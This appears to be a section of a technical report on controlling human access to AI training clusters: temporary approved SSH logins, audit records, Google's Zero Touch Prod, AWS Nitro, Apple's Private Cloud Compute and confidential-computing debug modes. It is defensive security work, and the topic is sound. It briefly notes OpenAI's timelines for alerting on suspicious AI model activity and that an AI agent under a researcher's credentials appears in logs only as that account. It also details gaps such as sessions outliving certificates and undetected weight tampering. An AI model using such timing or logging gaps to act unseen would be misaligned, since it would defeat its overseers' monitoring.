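When a job hangs, a fixed command can collect the stacks from every rank, and these usually identify the missing rank. If all ranks have stopped in the same AllReduce, the wrapper can allow py-spy's option for compiled functions, or run gdb, as NVIDIA recommends, with one fixed instruction. If the stacks don't explain the hang, a researcher needs an unrestricted debugger to look at variables and decide what to read next. That debugger lets them read everything in the rank's ordinary memory. Limiting each session to one rank of one job still helps, because one rank holds only a fragment of a large model's weights.

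For a driver fault, the numbered codes in the kernel log and the state of NVIDIA's background services often show which node to remove. A fixed command can return both, and another can restart a failed service. If the restart doesn't help, engineers should use a shell on the drained node. The shell gives full control of the machine, but there is no model on it, and the job has usually moved to a spare by then. Replay works only if the team runs it on the suspect machine, as Meta does with its small test job.

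These designs work worst for debugging loss spikes. A debug container can read ordinary memory, while the gradients and weights are on the GPU. CUDA-GDB can read them, but it stops the GPU and therefore the whole run. If the program already records each layer's gradient size and each rank's loss, a fixed command can return them, and they may show that a single rank or batch caused the spike. Otherwise the researcher has to rerun the step with the real weights and change one thing at a time. Reduced permissions can't protect the weights during that work, so the node has to protect them through a closed network and a limit on what the researcher can copy out.

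## How do temporary, approved and recorded logins work?

When narrower tools can't explain a fault, a researcher needs an ordinary shell with its full power. Just-in-time access lets a company decide who gets that shell, on which machine and for how long, and record the session. These controls work well against stolen accounts and forgotten permissions, but much less well against a researcher who has a good reason to log in and then misuses the session.

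### One request from start to finish

Suppose the eight-rank job from the earlier examples hangs again. This time all the ranks are stuck in the same AllReduce, and a researcher wants to use gdb freely on node B. With invented times, the request might go like this:

| Minute | What happens | What the system records |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The researcher asks for one hour on node B because "job 4172 hung at step 1,200" | Name, machine, reason |
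| 1 | The access service checks that the researcher may ask for this cluster and alerts possible approvers | Result of the check |
| 6 | A colleague looks up job 4172, sees that it has hung and approves | Approver's name |
| 7 | A certificate authority signs the researcher's SSH key, valid until minute 67 | The certificate's serial number |
| 8 | The researcher connects to the access broker, which opens a session on node B | Start time and the researcher's address |
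| 8–35 | The researcher examines the stuck process | What they type and see |
| 35 | The researcher logs out | End time |
| 67 | The certificate expires, and the broker closes any session still open | Expiry |
| Next day | Someone else compares the record with the reason | Reviewer's conclusion |

The stated reason is useful because the approver can check it. If job 4172 were running normally, the approver would see that the request made no sense. A reason such as "debugging" would give the approver nothing to check. The broker also has to be the only way to log in to node B. If the node accepts SSH connections from other machines, the researcher can log in without being recorded.

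A researcher can keep some access after their login certificate expires. An SSH server checks the certificate when a session begins, and an open session normally continues after the certificate expires, so the broker has to close it. Even then, a program the researcher left in the background may keep running, and a cloud key they copied still works. If they added an SSH key to the node, as the ShadowRay 2.0 attackers did, they may be able to log in again without approval.

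### What an SSH certificate contains

A user who logs in with an SSH key keeps the private half of the key, and each machine they log in to usually has the public half in a list of accepted keys. As Google's *Announcing HIBA* (2021) points out, administrators then have to change the target machine whenever they give or withdraw access. On a cluster with thousands of nodes, some of which are always out for repair, an old key can easily remain on a few.

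With certificates, a node needs to store only the public key of a certificate authority, a service that the company trusts to vouch for its users. The authority signs the user's public key together with a short list of conditions, and the node checks the signature. The developers of OpenSSH, the most widely used SSH software, define what the list can contain. For the login to node B, it might look like this:

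| Entry | Purpose | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Named accounts | Accounts the holder may log in to | One debugging account |
| Validity period | When the certificate works | Minute 7 to minute 67 |
| Key ID | Text that identifies the user in login records | Researcher's name and request number |
| Source address | Machines from which the node accepts the certificate | The access broker |
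| Forced command | Runs one command, whatever the user asks for | None |
| Permissions | Allow a terminal, port forwarding and similar features | Terminal only |

Certificates for other systems can use the same conditions. An example command in GitHub's *About SSH certificate authorities* issues a certificate that lasts a day and works only from listed IP addresses. A certificate can also require the user to confirm each login on a hardware key with a PIN or fingerprint.

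An SSH server must refuse a certificate that contains a restriction it doesn't recognise, but it may ignore a permission it doesn't recognise. An outdated server may therefore turn away a legitimate user, but it should not drop a restriction by mistake. An empty list of accounts is more dangerous because, under OpenSSH's specification, it makes the certificate valid for every account, so the certificate authority should always fill in the list.

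A user without permission to open a terminal can still send single commands over SSH, including ones that copy files. A forced command prevents this, and for ordinary hangs it could run the stack-printing program that a team has approved. But a forced command won't work for a researcher who needs an unrestricted debugger, and reaching a notebook through SSH requires port forwarding.

If the nodes still accept keys from the old lists, anyone with a session can add a permanent key, so administrators have to switch the lists off. The certificate authority's private key also becomes the most valuable secret in the system, because whoever controls it can issue a certificate for any account on any node that trusts the authority.

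### HIBA adds rules about machines

An ordinary certificate doesn't limit which machines the user may enter. If the debugging account exists on every node, a certificate meant for node B also works on node A. HIBA (Host Identity Based Authorization), an addition to OpenSSH that Google released in 2021, adds that limit.

The authority gives each node a certificate that lists the node's properties, such as owner and location. It also adds a grant to the user's certificate, listing the properties a node must have. When the user connects, a small program on the node compares the grant with the node's certificate. According to Google's *HIBA*, the node refuses the login if the grant names a property the node lacks. If the grant leaves a property out, any value for it is acceptable.

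Suppose every node's certificate lists the domain "train" and the name of the node's current run. A grant for the domain "train" and run 17 allows logins only to the nodes of run 17. If the run is left out, the grant allows logins to the whole cluster. The domain is the only entry HIBA always requires, which at least keeps separate groups of machines apart.

Before signing, the authority checks a list of the grants each user may request. This check covers only eligibility, so a company that also wants a second person's approval has to add that step before the authority signs.

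The node authorizes logins without contacting any other service, so they work even when central systems are down. The drawback is that withdrawing a permission doesn't take effect on the node immediately. Administrators can revoke a whole OpenSSH certificate by distributing a revocation list to the nodes, but HIBA doesn't yet support revoking a single grant. Google notes that a short-lived certificate often expires before such a list arrives.

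HIBA suits machines that do the same work for months better than it suits a training cluster. If the host certificates name the current run, the certificate authority has to issue new ones whenever the scheduler gives nodes to another job. HIBA grants can also specify hostnames, so it is simpler for the access service to look up which nodes job 4172 is using and put their names in the grant.

### Logins tied to a job

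On a Slurm cluster, the login module pam_slurm_adopt uses the scheduler's records to admit users only to nodes where they have a running job. The running job counts as permission, so users don't need a colleague's approval or a stated reason to log in. The module doesn't record what users type or restrict researchers' access to their own runs. If a team launches its runs from one account, the module admits the whole team.

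The module is also easy to set up incorrectly. In April 2026, a data scientist reported on SchedMD's mailing list for Slurm users that his site had blocked logins to nodes where the user had no job. But once logged in, users could exceed their job's resources, and their SSH sessions continued after the job ended. Lambers (2026) replied by asking whether the site had disabled pam_systemd, a common Linux login module that conflicts with Slurm's. If that was the cause, trying to log in without a job would not reveal that sessions could outlast their jobs, because the module still blocked those logins.

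SchedMD describes some other problems:

- Jobs that started before an administrator turned on a required Slurm setting have nothing for the module to attach a session to.
- If a user has several jobs on a node and the module can't tell which one they came from, it normally picks the newest. The session may then end with the wrong job.
- Multi-factor login, such as a password plus a hardware key, may prevent the module from attaching the session at all.

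A company that wants both job-bound logins and hardware keys can avoid the conflict with multi-factor login by checking the hardware key earlier, at the broker or when the authority issues the certificate.

For sites that keep the module on shared storage, SchedMD also suggests a setting that makes the node skip the check if the module's file is missing. Staff can then still log in while the storage is down, but so can everyone else who has a valid key. CoreWeave uses the same setting in its instructions for SUNK. SUNK nodes run in containers that lose the login rule whenever they restart, so a script has to put it back each time.

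### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclose

The two-party control that Anthropic described in May 2025 resembles the first seven minutes of the timeline. An employee who needs access to model weights uses a physical security key, gives a justification and gets authorization from a second person at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically after a limited period.

Anthropic's main argument for two-party control is that it makes the takeover of one employee's account less likely to expose the weights. The thief has to ask another person for approval that day, and that person may call the account's real owner. If approval were yearly, the thief would inherit any access the owner already had.

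In the same document, Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its remaining tasks. Some access therefore probably did not follow the standard process, but Anthropic did not say which controls had exceptions.

OpenAI manages access through a service called AccessManager. OpenAI explained in June 2024 that a policy for each resource determines who decides on requests and how strict the rules are. Storage that holds model weights requires multi-party approval, and permissions for sensitive resources lapse unless the user renews them. Renewals need the same scrutiny as first requests, because a permission that people renew without thinking is nearly permanent.

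OpenAI also used GPT-4 to suggest roles. When a user searches for a resource, the model proposes specific roles that grant access to it. People who don't know which role they need tend to ask for a broad one, so this could reduce excess access without refusing anyone's request. A person still checks the suggestion, since the model may propose the wrong role.

In its August 2026 account of the changes after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said it was improving how it collects and monitors security logs, but did not mention AccessManager.

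Both companies presented these controls mainly as protection for weights and other sensitive resources. Neither explained whether opening a shell on a training node needs the same approval. This could be a large gap, because the job's account can already read its checkpoints, and someone who opens a shell in the job may get that access without requesting permission for the storage. The companies also didn't disclose how long a permission lasts or how many requests approvers refuse, so outsiders can't tell how strict either system is in practice.

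### What the record misses

Kubernetes can log every request that reaches its API server, the central program that handles instructions to the cluster. Kubernetes' *Auditing* lists what an entry can include, such as the user, the time, the action and its object. Administrators have to supply a policy that specifies which requests to record, because the server logs no requests without one.

Even a complete log of requests contains little of what happens in an interactive session. When a user opens a shell with `kubectl exec`, the request contains the command that starts the shell. Whatever they type next travels inside the open connection and doesn't create new requests. *Kubectl-r[ex]ec* (Natko, 2025) describes how the payments company Adyen recorded what users typed in these sessions.

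Adyen's engineers use a modified command that sends the request to an access broker, which Adyen calls a proxy. The proxy passes the session on to the API server and records each keystroke. A separate rule makes the API server refuse any `kubectl exec` request that did not come through the proxy, so it refuses all of them when the proxy is down. The published code, *kubectl-rexec*, requires Kubernetes 1.30, or 1.29 with an extra setting.

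Natko's published rule covers only `kubectl exec`. Kubernetes also lets users attach to a process already running in a container, which is how they normally get a terminal in a debug container. An administrator who copied the rule without also limiting attach would let users open unrecorded sessions.

A keystroke record can also be accurate and still say very little. Suppose the researcher on node B types `python check.py`, and the script sends a checkpoint to an outside machine. Different records would contain different parts of the theft:

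| Record | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Kubernetes audit log | The researcher opened a shell |
| Keystrokes | `python check.py` |
| Commands linked to network activity | The script ran and connected to an outside machine |
| Storage log | The job's account read a checkpoint, as it does after every restart |

The third kind of record is the most useful here. Sysdig's *Activity Audit* describes a commercial tool that links a user's commands to the network connections and file changes they cause. The tool follows interactive commands (those run in a terminal), so it could miss a script that the user schedules to run after logging out.

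An AI agent may now act under a researcher's credentials. Iddio's vendor blog post *Kubernetes Audit Logging Is Not Enough* warns that the audit log identifies only the account.

The records can also be incomplete. Kubernetes can send log entries to another machine in batches, but in that mode it drops entries that arrive faster than it can send them. A stricter mode makes a request fail if the server can't record it. That mode is safer for logins, but it applies to the whole API server, so a logging fault could also stop ordinary work.

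Google scans the commands that people run over SSH for malicious behaviour, but calls this detection "inherently reactive and vulnerable to evasion and obfuscation." A thief with a fast connection can copy the weights in minutes, so a reviewer who reads the record the next day is too late to stop the theft. Even fast monitoring may be too slow. When its monitoring system finds suspicious activity by its AI models, OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff then have up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they should pause the activity. On that timetable, the researcher's 27-minute session could be over before the first alert.

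Records are more useful for deciding afterwards what to distrust. Kubernetes' *Using Admission Controllers to Detect Container Drift at Runtime* (2021) describes how Box, a business file-storage company, treats a container as altered once someone has opened a shell in it. Box's tool, *kube-exec-controller*, detects these containers and removes their pods after a set time, which users can extend.

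On a training cluster, removing a pod would normally stop the job. The replacement would have clean software, but it would load the latest checkpoint, which could contain changes someone made to the weights through the shell. To remove those changes, the team would have to restart from a checkpoint saved before the login and repeat the training since then. That is a lot to redo after a routine debugging session, so a team might do it only when the record of the session looks suspicious.

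### Approvers who always agree

A second person's approval adds little protection if that person never refuses. Suppose a team makes 20 requests on each of 250 working days, and one of the 5,000 is malicious. An approver who accepts every request without reading it will be right 4,999 times, and nobody can tell this approver from a careful one until the malicious request arrives.

A careful approver can also be fooled, because a thief and an honest researcher may give the same reason. The approver can confirm that job 4172 has hung and that the researcher is on the team without learning what the researcher will do in the session. A close colleague understands the request best, but may find it awkward to refuse, especially if the person asking is senior.

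Even careless approval has some value, because an attacker with one stolen account has to alert another employee, and an insider has to leave a written reason that investigators can later compare with the session. These benefits disappear if approvers share a channel where the first person to see a request clicks "yes" and everyone else ignores it.

The most promising remedy is to send approvers fewer requests. If fixed commands handle ordinary hangs without approval, requests for a full shell become rare enough for approvers to read. Google also requires staff requesting access to its more sensitive services to cite an ongoing production emergency, which an approver can look up. A company could test its approvers by occasionally sending a request they should refuse, such as one for a job that has already finished. If they approve most of these, the approval step is mainly adding delay.

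### Break-glass access

Break-glass access is for when the normal route has failed, for example because the access service is down, the certificate authority can't sign certificates, or no approver is responding. A hung run doesn't justify it on its own, however expensive the idle GPUs are, because the researcher can still request a normal temporary login.

The emergency route can't depend on systems that may have failed, so Google keeps its lockout keys offline. HIBA is also suitable because the access check runs on the node itself. By checking the hostname, HIBA can even admit someone to a node whose own certificate is corrupt. The user still needs a signed certificate, so the company has to issue some in advance or keep a separate way to sign them.

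A break-glass login may have had no approver, so a reviewer has to check afterwards whether it was justified. The reviewer should not be the person who used the access, and should work from logs that the user could not edit. They need to establish who logged in and why the normal route was unavailable, and check both against the access service's own records. They should then compare the full transcript with the stated reason and look for anything the session left behind, such as altered files, new keys or background programs.

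The company should also replace the emergency key and any credentials the user could have read. If the session touched a training node, the reviewer should note the last checkpoint before the login and the first one after it. Engineers can then rerun the training between those checkpoints on clean machines to check whether the session changed the model.

Google audits every grant of temporary access to its most critical services, whether or not the grant bypassed the normal route. It can do this because such grants are very rare, and it uses the audits to find out which tools would have made the login unnecessary. A research cluster that issues 20 temporary logins a day could hardly examine each one as thoroughly. It could review a sample of ordinary sessions in detail, but it should still review every break-glass login in full.

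## How do large cloud companies run production with almost no human logins?

Google has built other ways to do most of the work that once required a login. Its staff now need temporary access to its most critical services so rarely that Google can audit every grant. Some machines at Amazon and Apple allow no logins, even in an emergency. These companies mostly run finished software, so only part of their approach suits a cluster where researchers are still working on the model.

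### The Zero Touch Prod rule

*Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019), presented at SREcon, a conference for engineers who keep large services running, describes Google's rule of the same name for changes to its production systems. Every change must be made by automation, checked beforehand by software, or made through an audited emergency mechanism. An engineer can still decide to restart a service, but shouldn't log in to a machine and do it by hand.

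Two of the talk's three scenarios are accidents. In one, an engineer wants to shut down a service in a cluster that has no users, but types the wrong cluster name and stops the service in a busy cluster. In the other, an engineer writes a quick script to reboot some servers and delete old data over SSH. Nobody reviews the script, and a mistake in how it selects its targets makes it run on every machine at once. The third scenario is sabotage by an engineer or by someone who has stolen an engineer's credentials.

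Google's engineers examined a sample of the company's reports on past outages and estimated that the rule could have prevented or reduced about 13% of the outages in scope. This estimate depends on Google's own judgment of what would have happened under the rule. Czapiński and Wolafka say that the savings were much larger than the cost of adopting the rule, but give neither figure.

They also calculated how risk grows with the number of people who have access. Suppose each engineer has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake that causes a major outage. The chance that at least one of n engineers does so is

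1 − 0.999^n

For a team of 14, this is about 1.4%. For 100 such teams, or 1,400 people, it is about 75%. The 0.1% is an assumption, and the formula treats each person's mistakes as independent. But the calculation shows why a company might restrict access even if it trusts every employee. At the same rate, a laboratory with 200 people who could log in to its training cluster would have about an 18% chance of a major accident.

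Requiring a second person's approval would lower these figures. If approvers caught half the mistakes, the chance for 1,400 people would fall from 75% to about 50%. If they caught nine in ten, it would fall to about 13%.

Automation can also cause outages, so Google limits it too. Each automated system gets permission only for its own task. A central safety check runs before risky changes and can block the shutdown of a service that users are still connected to. Rate limits prevent automation from changing everything at once. Czapiński and Wolafka argue that a bug in automation has to be fixed only once, while new team members can repeat old mistakes.

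### No Persons

Google uses a set of controls called No Persons, or NoPe, to remove people's standing access to production. Previously, the engineers who ran a service were permanent members of the group that controlled it, so they could run any program with the service's authority and read its users' data.

Google first made its job system check that software came from reviewed code. This stopped engineers from running programs of their own, but Czapiński and Wolafka point out that an engineer could still shut down a service or bring back an old version with a known security flaw. Google then routed access through safe proxies, which recorded each action and limited how much user data anyone could read. An engineer could still act alone, so Google began requiring a second person's approval.

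Google describes four controls in the current version:

- An engineer who asks for access needs a business reason and another authorised person's approval.
- Engineers work through safe proxies that accept only a defined set of commands.
- Nobody permanently belongs to a production role. Engineers request membership through access on demand, usually for less than a day.
- Google monitors these temporary memberships and reviews them periodically.

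For its most critical services, Google requires a second person's approval even in an emergency, unless its own controls have locked everyone out. It applied the strictest level of control to products such as its Cloud SQL database and to Borg, but not to everything. In June 2024 it was still working to make the controls easier for other teams to adopt, and it said some services needed more time.

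### A command that runs and a command that waits

Suppose an engineer is investigating a service that is running out of disk space. They send the safe proxy a command to list how much space each part of the service is using. The proxy records the request, checks that the engineer belongs to a permitted group, and finds that the command needs no approval. It then runs the command and returns the figures immediately.

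The engineer then asks the proxy to delete some old files. The proxy again records the request and checks the engineer's group, but its policy requires a second person to approve deletions, so it holds the command. A separate approval service notifies the people allowed to approve or reject it. A colleague reads the command and the engineer's reason for it, then approves it, and the proxy runs it and sends back the output. If nobody approves the command, the proxy doesn't run it.

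Google makes this distinction to save its staff work, since reading resource use harms nothing.

The service accepts administrative commands only from the proxy. In a book chapter on safe proxies, Google explains how it did this for its existing command-line tools, which would have been a lot of work to change one by one. Engineers send the whole command to a program called Tool Proxy, which runs the tool. A policy for each tool lists who may use it and who must approve. To catch mistakes, the policy can also include a test, such as a sample command that it should allow.

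Google also lists the disadvantages of proxies. They cost money to maintain, and if one fails, everyone who depends on it loses access. A policy mistake can admit people who shouldn't have access or block people who should. An attacker who controls the proxy has a central place from which to reach many systems, although the proxy doesn't run requests under a powerful role of its own. Some engineers resist using proxies because they prefer to connect directly.

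Each kind of failure therefore needs its own emergency route. If the approval service is down, an engineer can ask to act alone and give a reason, and the request should alert the security staff. If the proxy can't send its logs to the central store, its operators can let it save them locally. If the proxy itself is down, the engineer can request temporary membership of the production group, which restores the old kind of access.

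### Weaknesses in other companies' proxies

Many companies build their own version of this system. *Testing Zero Touch Production Platforms and Safe Proxies*, by the security company Doyensec, lists the faults that the company has most often found when testing them. It doesn't cover Google's proxies or give numbers, and Doyensec sells such tests, but the faults are specific enough for a laboratory to check for.

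Several weaknesses can affect the approval step. Companies often send approval requests through a chat program, and an attacker may be able to forge a message, suppress a notification or replay an old approval. An engineer who can edit group membership can add an account to the approvers' group. The web page where staff propose and approve commands may also have ordinary web security flaws.

The command check can fail too. Suppose a proxy lets researchers print log files and checks only that the requested path starts with `/logs/`. The path `/logs/../checkpoints/` passes this check, but the two dots mean "go up one folder", so the researcher gets the checkpoints. The proxy has to work out which file the path leads to before it checks whether that file is allowed. Doyensec also recommends strict lists of allowed arguments.

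Safety checks may rely on false information. For example, a rule may allow reboots only while most machines are running, but an attacker who can forge the machines' replies can make stopped machines appear to be running. The proxy's records can also be a risk because they may store command output, including any passwords in it.

Doyensec observes that operations teams usually drive these projects and care more about preventing outages than about keeping data secret. The same could happen on a training cluster, where a proxy might stop researchers from killing each other's jobs but fail to protect the weights because it lets any researcher print any file.

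### How Google took SSH away

Google used to run its machines over SSH. Borg made direct logins unnecessary for most staff, but Google says the logins continued because engineers sometimes needed them for debugging, found them useful for learning how the systems worked, and wanted them for disasters in which the usual tools might be down.

Google began by monitoring SSH centrally and controlling it with HIBA, its system for deciding who may log in to which machines. Both the target machine and a central proxy recorded each attempt. Google then stopped people from logging in to production on their own authority, and gave teams different replacements depending on their work:

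| Who | What they use now |
|---|---|
| Most teams that ran a few known commands | A narrow interface that does only those tasks |
| Teams that can't list their commands in advance | A proxy that checks each command |
| A few teams working on low-level infrastructure | A shell, after a second person approves |
| Staff locked out of the normal systems | A shell without approval, with a full transcript |
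| Developers testing new hardware or low-level software | A shell on test machines that run no production services |

Google prefers the narrow interfaces because each has only a few functions, which are easy to audit. They suit tasks that an engineer could write instructions for. Engineers use the proxy for faults that the instructions don't cover. A small program on each machine accepts commands only from this proxy, which a security team runs. The proxy checks the command's arguments, the reason given and how often the person has used it. An unusual debugging command can still run if another person approves it.

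Google says in one passage that another person must approve each command sent to a production machine, but elsewhere says that policies can let safe commands run without approval. The stricter rule may apply only to the proxies that replaced SSH.

Google gives no dates for these steps and doesn't say how many people still have shells. The order is still useful to a laboratory, because if a team monitors SSH first, it can see which commands people run and build interfaces for the common ones before it removes the logins. On a training cluster, the first interface would probably print the call stacks of a hung job.

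### Amazon's Nitro hosts

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, runs the virtual machines it rents out on its Nitro System, a combination of hardware and software. AWS says that no person or system can log in to the physical servers, known as hosts, or read the memory of customers' machines. It says its staff maintain a host only through a limited set of administrative commands, none of which can reach customer data.

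The management component on each AWS host never starts a connection to the network that controls it. *Passive communications design* explains that the component waits for authenticated commands and sends even routine measurements only when the control system requests them, so an outgoing connection would be a clear sign of a bug or a break-in.

The security company NCC Group reviewed the claim for AWS and found no gap in the design that would undermine it (Redford and Kuan, 2023, *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System*, the French version of the report). It also found no way for staff to run commands of their choice on a host, and no emergency procedure for bypassing the restrictions. Permissions for administrative commands expire quickly, and quotas limit how many resources one person can affect in a given period.

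The review is good evidence about the design but weaker evidence about the machines. Redford and Kuan relied mainly on interviews with AWS engineers and on AWS's documents, and ran no practical tests. They excluded the hypervisor (the program that separates virtual machines), the firmware and the Nitro cards themselves. They say they can't vouch for AWS's information or confirm that the machines match the design. Liguori wrote for AWS in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* that the report had "affirmed our claims", which is fair for claims about the design.

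AWS says the restriction occasionally prevents its staff from debugging a subtle fault on the affected machine. With the customer's agreement, they try to reproduce the fault on separate debugging hardware. AWS calls this less convenient but thinks it is better for its customers, and says it has to test more thoroughly before release as a result.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple left remote shells, interactive debugging and debugging tools out of these servers, which run only code that Apple has signed. They have no general logging system, so only measurements and logs that Apple specified and reviewed in advance leave them.

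Apple also rejects break-glass access. It argues that a company can control who uses an emergency login but that limiting what that person does once inside is "exceptionally difficult". An administrator trying to save data during an outage could accidentally copy users' private data, and criminals often try to steal administrators' credentials to get this access. Google accepts that risk so that it can recover from a lockout, while Apple is willing to have some faults be harder to fix.

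Outside researchers have examined more of Apple's design than NCC Group examined of Nitro. Apple publishes the software that its servers run, and its *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* offers up to $1 million for the most serious flaws. In *PCC* (2024), the security company Trail of Bits praised the conventional security as "excellent". This was a first reading based only on Apple's description, and the company warned that further review would depend on what code Apple released.

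Outsiders had more to test by 2026, but Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) found in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* that most of what Apple publishes is compiled code, which is hard to read. Outsiders also can't rebuild that code from source to check that it matches the source.

Attackers can still get into a server that has no shell. MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026) records a fault in the server software that might have let an attacker with a privileged network position obtain sensitive information. Apple has fixed it. According to Cyber Security News, the fault was in the first program to start on each server, which runs as root and installs other software. A training node without logins would also need a program to install software, and it would deserve the same scrutiny as a login.

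In June 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centres and NVIDIA GPUs. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* states that the ban on privileged access also applies there, though Apple was still phasing in the full protections during a summer preview. GPU servers can therefore run without logins when they serve a finished model. Apple's servers handle separate requests and delete the data after each one. Training is harder to run without logins because the servers depend on each other for weeks, and if one develops a fault that nobody can examine, the whole job may stop.

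### Does this work for research training?

The people who maintain a training cluster have the most in common with Amazon's operators. They need to restart machines, replace GPUs and read hardware errors, none of which requires access to the weights. A laboratory could give them a small set of administrative commands and no shell. But Redford and Kuan note that AWS accepts that a malicious operator could do about as much damage as a small hardware failure. In a large training job, one small failure can stop every rank. The commands would therefore need a stricter limit, such as requiring a second person's approval to restart a node in a running job.

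Researchers are more like AWS's customers than its operators, because they work on the weights themselves. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* explains that Nitro keeps out Amazon's staff, but a customer who also wants to keep out its own staff has to build a restricted machine image. Renting Nitro servers therefore doesn't by itself protect a laboratory's weights from its own researchers.

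Google's rule about code is the closest test of whether researchers could work with almost no production logins. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes how Borg's central controller checks each submitted job against the policy of the service it will run as, and gives the job the credentials it needs only if it passes. If a training run followed the default policy, a researcher who wanted to change the learning rate would first need a colleague to review the change.

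In an emergency, a Google engineer can run unreviewed code by setting a flag and giving a reason. Google saves a copy of the code and notifies its central security team and the service's owners. A separate process checks running jobs at least once a day and reports any that don't comply with the current policy.

These rules suit planned production runs much better than experiments. ByteDance already applies planned changes to its large jobs through a system that records each one, and a review step would add little to that. Google says its code rule can slow the early development of new systems and experiments with no sensitive data, so some workloads always run without it, on separate machines.

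That exemption wouldn't cover a researcher studying an unreleased model, since the weights are sensitive. Google makes another exception that may fit this case better. In its account of Binary Authorization for Borg, Google says that "iterative development of machine learning code" isn't well suited to human review before the code runs. Google uses "alternative controls" instead but doesn't describe them.

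Google has published the most detailed account of working without logins, but it doesn't appear to have published how it controls access to the machines that train its Gemini models. It may use No Persons for the largest runs and looser rules for experiments, though nothing public confirms this. Google's public account therefore doesn't show whether its own model researchers can work without logins.

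## Can a training job be attested and still be debugged?

Google's and Amazon's controls protect a model only if the company running the machines enforces them. Confidential computing moves part of that enforcement into the processor, so a laboratory can hide its weights from the server operators. Engineers can still debug a protected job, but mostly with tools they built into its software before it started. The chip makers' debug modes remove the secrecy that attestation is supposed to prove. A shell inside the protected machine doesn't change the start-up measurement.

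### How a protected node gets its keys

Normally, the hypervisor can read the memory of every virtual machine on its server, and so can an administrator who controls it. A confidential virtual machine, such as AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX, encrypts its memory with a key that the hypervisor can't read. It can also include NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs (the Hopper and Blackwell generations). On the H100, a Hopper GPU, the hypervisor then loses access to GPU memory as well, according to ACM Queue, a computing magazine. Data passing between the virtual machine and the GPU is encrypted and goes through a staging area called a bounce buffer.

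The machine also has to prove to an outsider that it has this protection. Suppose a laboratory rents a node and keeps the decryption key for its checkpoints on its own server, the verifier. On an AMD machine with an H100, the exchange would go roughly like this:

1. The host (the physical server and the software that manages it) loads the laboratory's software image. AMD's firmware hashes what the host loads, which gives the launch measurement.
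2. The software inside creates a pair of encryption keys and asks the firmware for a report, sending a hash of the public key with the request.
3. The firmware returns a report containing the measurement, the machine's settings and that hash, and signs it with a key unique to the chip.
4. The GPU supplies its own signed report.
5. The verifier checks the signatures, compares the measurements with an approved list and looks at the settings. If they pass, it encrypts the checkpoint key with the public key and sends it.

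The host relays these messages but can't read the checkpoint key. The AMD steps follow AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025), and the GPU step follows NVIDIA's description of the H100.

The hardware only supplies evidence, so the protection depends on what the verifier accepts. Google says in a security report on TDX 1.5 that customers can pay another service to do the checking but must remain responsible for the decision. In full confidential mode, NVIDIA's driver accepts no work until a "ready" setting is on, but a user can skip the GPU check by turning that setting on by hand.

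### What the debug modes open

On an AMD machine, debugging is controlled by one bit in the guest policy, a list of settings that the virtual machine's owner supplies at launch. If the bit is on, the host can ask the firmware to decrypt the virtual machine's memory, 4 KB at a time, and can also write to some of it. If the bit is off, the firmware returns an error. A patch for KVM, Linux's built-in hypervisor, uses the same method to read a virtual machine's saved processor registers, and fails if the policy forbids debugging. Nobody can change the policy while the virtual machine exists, even if it moves to another server.

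Intel has a similar debug attribute, which the host sets when it creates the protected machine. With the attribute on, the host can read and change the machine's memory and processor state. Intel's September 2025 specification calls such a machine "by nature, untrusted". Turning it on may not give an engineer a working debugger, because QEMU, a widely used program for running virtual machines, lists support for this kind of debugging as future work.

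NVIDIA's GPUs have three confidential computing (CC) modes: on, off and devtools. In "on" mode, the hardware disables the performance counters that profilers use, because an attacker could learn something about the data from them. Devtools mode makes the counters available again, according to a reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Is "CC mode = on" available?* NVIDIA (2025) warns that in devtools mode the "ready" setting is already on, so the driver accepts work without any check. A team that never attests its GPUs could therefore run real weights in this mode without noticing.

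| Setting | What it opens | How the report shows it | Can it change after start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD, bit 19 of the guest policy | The host can read and write the machine's memory | The report includes the whole policy | No |
| Intel, debug attribute | The host can read and change memory and processor state | The report includes the attribute | No |
| NVIDIA, devtools mode | Profilers can use the GPU's performance counters | The report identifies the mode, and attestation fails | Only by restarting the GPU |

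A verifier can check for debug mode automatically. The IETF's *TDX EAT profile* (2024), a draft format for Intel's attestation reports, represents the debug attribute as a true-or-false value.

### Why the verifier has to refuse

Suppose the eight-rank job hangs on a pair of rented, protected nodes, and an engineer wants to examine the stuck process from the host. The verifier released the checkpoint key because the attestation reports proved that the host couldn't read the machines' memory, which is the access the engineer now needs. If the team had turned on debug mode at the start, the host could have read the weights all along, and the verifier should have withheld the key. The team left it off, and nobody can turn it on now without restarting the machines, which would destroy the stuck process.

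A verifier could accept debug mode, but the attestation would then show only that a genuine processor started the approved software, because the host can change the memory afterwards. That may be enough for a laboratory that owns its servers and trusts the people who run them, but it offers little protection against a cloud provider.

Every node in a job has to follow the same rule, because if one runs in debug mode, its host can read whatever part of the weights that node holds. For a job on 60 nodes with eight GPUs each, the verifier has to check 60 virtual machines and 480 GPUs before it releases anything. In NVIDIA's eight-GPU protected mode, it also has to check the four switches that connect the GPUs on each node, or 240 switches in all.

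### A clean report from a machine with an open shell

The debug modes control access from outside the protected virtual machine. A tool such as py-spy, running inside it, doesn't need them because it reads memory through the machine's own kernel. Confidential computing therefore keeps out the cloud provider's staff, who were at the centre of the dispute over Anthropic's definition of an insider, but not a researcher who can log in to the virtual machine.

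Suppose the verifier approves a node at 9:00 and releases the key. At 10:00 a researcher opens a shell on the node, attaches gdb to the training process and changes some of the weights. At 11:00 the verifier requests a new report. AMD's firmware can supply one at any time, but its measurement still dates from the launch. The report has a valid signature, the debug bit is off and the measurement matches the approved list, so the report doesn't reveal the change. A provenance record that lists only the run's inputs would also miss it.

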